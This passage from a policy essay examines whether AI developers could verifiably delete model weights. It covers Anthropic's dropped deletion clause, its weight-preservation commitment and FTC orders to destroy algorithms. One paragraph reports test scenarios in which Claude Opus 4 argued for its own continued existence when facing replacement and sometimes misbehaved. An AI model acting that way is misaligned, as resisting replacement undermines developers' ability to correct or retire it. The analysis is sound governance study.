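Computing power is the closest thing AI has to uranium feed. Suppose a developer's chips performed 3 × 10²⁶ calculations over two years, and its declared training runs account for 2 × 10²⁶ of them. The missing third might have gone into an undeclared model, which would give inspectors good reason to look for one. But an employee could copy the declared model onto a portable drive with almost no computation, leaving no noticeable gap in the accounts. Records of computing power could therefore help inspectors learn how many models a developer trained, but not how many copies it kept.

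Errors are also more serious with model weights than with weapons. If the uranium balance in the example were wrong by 1 per cent, about 7 kilograms of uranium-235 would be missing. The IAEA could accept that, because its threshold is 25 kilograms, roughly the amount from which it can't rule out that someone could make a bomb. The 90 kilograms missing in the table would be far above that threshold. Similarly, the United States could have tolerated five hidden SS-20s among 654. But inspectors who found 599 of 600 copies of a model would have achieved very little, because the model could still be used from the remaining copy.

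Iraq's biological weapons resembled model weights more closely than its other weapons did. Duelfer thought that Iraq could preserve its ability to make them more easily than it could preserve any other weapons programme, with perhaps a couple of dozen experts, ordinary civilian equipment and almost no continuing activity. A small sample of bacteria can also grow into a large stock, much as one copy of a model can become thousands. But inspectors could still track the supplies used to grow the bacteria. Blix pointed out that Iraq's declaration omitted 650 kilograms of imported growth medium, which he calculated was enough for about 5,000 litres of concentrated anthrax. Making a hidden copy of a model doesn't require any special ingredient that a supplier would have a record of selling.

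## What AI developers have promised or been ordered to delete or keep

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) contained the clearest promise by a leading AI developer to destroy one of its own models. The policy, a voluntary framework for keeping the company's models from causing catastrophes, took effect in May 2025. For a model that it couldn't protect well enough from thieves, Anthropic wrote: "In the security context, we will delete model weights." About nine months later, the company replaced the policy with a version that has no such clause.

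### The deletion clause

The policy set *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which a model would need better safeguards. One was the ability to significantly help someone with a basic technical education make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Another was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. A model that reached either threshold would need security good enough to stop criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing its weights.

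Deletion came late in the process that Anthropic described:

1. Anthropic tests a model, and treats it as having crossed a threshold if it can't show that the model is well below it.
2. If the required security isn't ready, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy can approve a quicker measure that protects the weights equally well, such as storing them on an isolated network used for nothing else.
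3. If no such measure is adequate, Anthropic deletes the weights.
4. Anthropic also pauses the training of any model that is at least as capable until the required security is in place.

Anthropic thought it would rarely have to go beyond the second step. The fourth step is the most relevant to a pause, because it would have stopped the company from simply retraining the model it had deleted. Rebuilding the model would have taken at least as long as Anthropic needed to improve its security.

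The clause was about theft, however, and Anthropic didn't offer it as a way to reassure rivals. It didn't provide for outsiders to watch the deletion or look for other copies. Anthropic did plan to hire a third party about once a year to check whether it had followed its main procedures, but the review wouldn't cover "substantive outcomes". Version 2.2 also narrowed the list of thieves that Anthropic's security had to stop, leaving out sophisticated insiders, who are best placed to keep a copy of a model the company has officially deleted.

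A footnote also allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. The reasoning was that the company would then be adding little to the total risk. Anthropic would publicly acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act. The duty to delete could therefore have lapsed when a competitor behaved recklessly, which is also when a developer in a failing pause would most want to keep its model.

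Anthropic introduced the stronger security for some models in May 2025, and there is no public sign that it ever deleted a model under the clause. Other leading developers don't appear to have made a similar promise. In its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, OpenAI said it would halt further development of a model with "critical" capabilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. Halting development would leave the existing weights in storage.

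### How the promise disappeared

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 without the deletion clause. The list of changes describes the new version only as a comprehensive rewrite, and Anthropic's (2026) post explaining its reasons doesn't mention deletion, so a reader had to compare the two policies to notice the removal. Anthropic's summaries for versions 3.1 to 3.3 mention nothing that would restore the clause, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, doesn't include it.

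Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone, and Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that found security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

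In the new policy Anthropic added an argument about competition. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separated what it would do regardless of others from what it thought the whole industry should do. It now promises to delay development in two situations:

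- It has, or will soon have, a model that could dramatically speed up AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good.

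In version 3.1 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause in other circumstances too.

The second promise is close to the preferences of a player in an assurance game, but it is much less useful to a rival that is waiting for someone else to go first. Anthropic also decides for itself whether the evidence about its competitors is strong enough, so a rival can't easily predict when the promise will apply.

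The rewrite shows how easily a company can withdraw a voluntary promise. Under version 2.2, the chief executive and the officer in charge proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees some of the company's decisions. Anthropic had to publish the new version before it took effect, but it didn't need any outsider's agreement, whereas Schelling's house buyer had to pay someone to cancel his bet.

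Anthropic could withdraw a promise to delete a model in the same way, but it could not undo a deletion. A rival therefore shouldn't rely much on a developer's promise that it will delete its model if the pause reaches some later stage, unless someone else can enforce that promise.

The rewrite can be read more charitably, since Anthropic announced it openly and says it chose to act before its models reached the levels at which it doubted it could comply. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research centre GovAI, concludes that being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments that a company won't follow. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies. If they do, the rewrite will have made every developer's promises a little less believable, even those the developer meant to keep.

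Parts of the new policy might make a later deletion easier to check. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical development work, which inspectors could use to trace where checkpoints went. It has also promised to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any model it has analysed publicly. Rivals would then at least learn that some withheld models existed, though a model kept unused in storage apparently wouldn't trigger this rule.

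### The promise to keep models

Anthropic published *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* on 4 November 2025, while the deletion clause was still in force. In it, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases, and of every model it deploys for significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists.

Anthropic gave the reasons that Häggström discusses, which are research, safety, AI welfare and users' attachment to old models. It called welfare its most speculative concern. The safety concern came from fictional test scenarios in which Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, particularly by a model that didn't share its values. Claude strongly preferred ethical means, but it sometimes misbehaved in worrying ways when the testers left it none. Anthropic hoped that preserving weights would give models less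 reason to resist retirement. It also wanted to avoid "irreversibly closing any doors", which is the argument from option value.

For the sixteen weeks before version 3.0 took effect, the two promises could have conflicted. If Anthropic had discovered that a released model was far more dangerous than it had thought, and couldn't secure the weights, the scaling policy would have required it to delete them. The November commitment would have required it to keep them, because it contains no exception for safety. Anthropic later dropped the duty to delete but kept the preservation commitment, which its *Model deprecations* page for software developers still referred to in mid-2026.

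The commitment may not have changed much in practice. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, writes that it formalises what he assumed and hoped Anthropic was already doing. Anthropic called it a small and low-cost step. Anthropic has been more cautious about promising to keep models available to users, which is much more expensive. It retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users, without committing to do the same for other models, according to its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

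Häggström's objection that keeping a severely dangerous model could be reckless has some support among people who care about AI welfare. The essay *Model weight preservation* calls it "fairly compelling". The essay also argues that an unconditional promise to keep models isn't credible, and that people would find one with safety exceptions easier to believe. That seems right, because people can imagine an emergency in which Anthropic would delete a model despite its promise.

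The same essay argues that preservation probably does little for the models. Preserving a person's DNA wouldn't keep that person alive, even if someone later used it to make a clone. Unlike DNA, weights encode a psychology, but an exact psychological double in a distant galaxy wouldn't help anyone survive either. If an AI system has interests at all, they might belong to a particular piece of running hardware, or to a single conversation that moves between machines, and a file in storage preserves neither. On this view, deleting the file would do little harm beyond what the company had already done by switching the model off.

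This reasoning could be wrong, and a model might want its weights preserved for other reasons. The essay also quotes Mowshowitz's argument that future models will know how developers treated earlier ones and form expectations from it. If he is right, a company that promised to keep its models and then destroyed one to satisfy a competitor might find later models harder to reassure.

### Whether the promise covers a withheld model

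A withheld model isn't publicly released, so Anthropic's commitment covers it only if the company has put it to significant internal use. Anthropic doesn't define "significant". The commitment almost certainly covers a model that hundreds of engineers use every day to write code, and probably doesn't cover one that researchers tested for a few weeks and then shelved. Whether it covers the unreleased version of Claude that an Anthropic mathematician used for a proof could depend on how many other people were using it.

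Anthropic has promised to keep the kind of model a rival has most reason to fear, one that the company already relies on heavily for research. It could delete an unused model without breaking that promise, but the rival would gain less. If Anthropic expected to join a pause and wanted to stay free to delete its newest model, it would have to limit internal use of that model from the start, which would also limit how much the model could contribute to its successor.

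The reasons for preservation are weaker for a model that nobody outside the company has used, because no customers are attached to it. *On Deprecations*, an essay on the retirement of AI models, describes a gradient from a forgotten dream to a life lived and lost, and places a released model much closer to the lost life than it places a training state that was never deployed. The research argument for preservation is stronger, however, since a withheld model may be the most capable one available and the least studied.

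Anthropic could avoid the conflict by putting the weights in custody instead of deleting them. It promised to preserve them but didn't specify where, or who would hold the keys, and regular proofs of retention would show that the keeper still had them. An outside keeper might limit Anthropic's ability to make the model available again, which was part of the promise's purpose, but this would depart from the promise much less than deletion would. Anthropic could also add an exception now for models that it deletes under a verified international agreement. Adding the exception only when a rival demanded a deletion would look worse, because Anthropic would be changing one long-term promise to make another.

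None of this binds OpenAI, which doesn't appear to have made a comparable promise and could delete GPT-6.1 Astra without breaking one.

### Orders to destroy algorithms

American regulators have forced companies to destroy models, although none was a frontier language model. One of these companies, Everalbum, made a photo storage app called Ever and settled in 2021 with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about face recognition and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts, despite telling them it would delete the photos. Everalbum had also used faces from users' photos to develop face recognition software that it sold to businesses.

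Everalbum had to delete the photos from closed accounts and the face data it had taken without proper consent. It also had to delete any model or algorithm it had developed, even partly, with users' biometric information. The company had 90 days to destroy the models and then had to confirm the destruction to the FTC in a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury.

The FTC made similar demands in later cases. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo agreed to pay $1.5 million and destroy any algorithms derived from data collected improperly through a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. The FTC said the companies had collected data from children under 13 without proper parental consent. In 2023 the camera maker Ring had to delete models and algorithms derived from customers' videos that its staff had reviewed unlawfully. In December 2023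 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted similar terms for its face recognition system, and also had to tell outside companies that had received its images to delete them.

These companies certified their own deletions. The FTC could demand further reports and records and ask to interview staff, but the deletion terms didn't provide for inspectors to search the company's storage for remaining copies. The FTC therefore relied on a large penalty rather than a low miss rate. Lying in a sworn statement is a crime, and a company that violates an FTC order can owe more than $50,000 for each violation. Part of the risk falls on the person who signs the statement, who may have little to gain from a hidden model.

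That probably works fairly well for a face recognition product. The company makes money by selling it, and customers, competitors and former employees might notice if an old version stayed on sale. But a frontier model can be worth a great deal to a developer that never shows it to anyone. A foreign government would also have little reason to trust an American company's sworn statement to an American agency.

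The FTC wanted to stop companies from profiting from data they shouldn't have had, and it let them train replacements on other data. Everalbum, by then renamed Paravision, said it had already launched a newer face recognition model built without Ever users' photos. If so, it lost very little by destroying the old one. The orders are good evidence that the law can compel a company to delete a model, but they don't show that a rival would find the deletion convincing.

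The FTC probably could not order a deletion simply to support a pause, because it can act only on a violation of law. It might be able to punish a company that lied to consumers about a deletion. If a false announcement misled investors about something important, securities law could apply too. Nobody seems to have tested either idea on model weights, but such penalties would make faking a deletion riskier, at least for a company whose own government wanted to enforce them.

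### Who could stop a deletion

The best-established obstacle is the duty to keep evidence. Under American law, a company that reasonably expects a lawsuit has to preserve relevant material, including electronic files, and a judge can penalise it for failing to. Destroying records in order to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime that carries up to 20 years in prison. These duties already affect AI companies. In May 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, because the New York Times and other publishers were suing it for copyright infringement. When Anthropic settled a lawsuit with authors that year for $1.5 billion, it agreed to destroy its pirated copies of their books, but only once it no longer had to preserve them as evidence. (The settlement didn't require it to destroy any models.)

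How far this extends to weights is mostly conjecture. A withheld model could plausibly be evidence if it had taken part in an attack like the one on Hugging Face, or if authors accused it of memorising their books. A court might let the developer delete all but one copy, which would stay sealed until the case ended. That would be a sensible legal compromise, but from a foreign rival's point of view the model would still exist, in the custody of an American court.

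Shareholders are in a weaker position to object. Courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, generally don't overrule directors who made an informed decision in good faith. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must also balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. That should make it easier to defend destroying a valuable model for the sake of a pause. But no court is known to have considered such a case, and investors who had put tens of billions of dollars into a company might well sue.

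Opponents of a deletion would have to go to court before it happened, since a judge can't restore deleted weights. Preparing a deletion that inspectors could verify would take weeks, which would give opponents time to seek an order stopping it. A developer could avoid this by destroying the model overnight and announcing it afterwards, but then it would have no outside witnesses, like Iraq when it secretly destroyed banned weapons in 1991.

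Lenders and business partners could object to deletion under their contracts. A lender that had accepted a company's intellectual property as security would probably have forbidden the company to destroy valuable parts of it. A partner might have a right to use the model, or already hold a copy. For example, OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with Microsoft gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's models until 2032. Whether such rights cover a model that OpenAI never releases would depend on the contract, but a rival would reasonably ask for assurances from Microsoft as well as OpenAI.

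A developer may find its own government's objection to deletion the hardest to overrule. The Defense Production Act lets the US president require companies to accept and prioritise orders considered necessary for national defence, and the Constitution allows the government to take private property for public use if it pays fair compensation. It is unsettled whether the government could use either power to stop a company from destroying a model. A private request might be enough, because the government buys AI services, controls exports and can put pressure on a company in many other ways.

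A developer's government could ask for a copy of the weights before the developer deletes them. If an intelligence agency had that copy, the developer could truthfully say that it had deleted all of its own, and a rival state would be no safer. A foreign government that took a deletion seriously would therefore want the developer's government to promise that it held no copy, and that promise would be even harder to check than the developer's.
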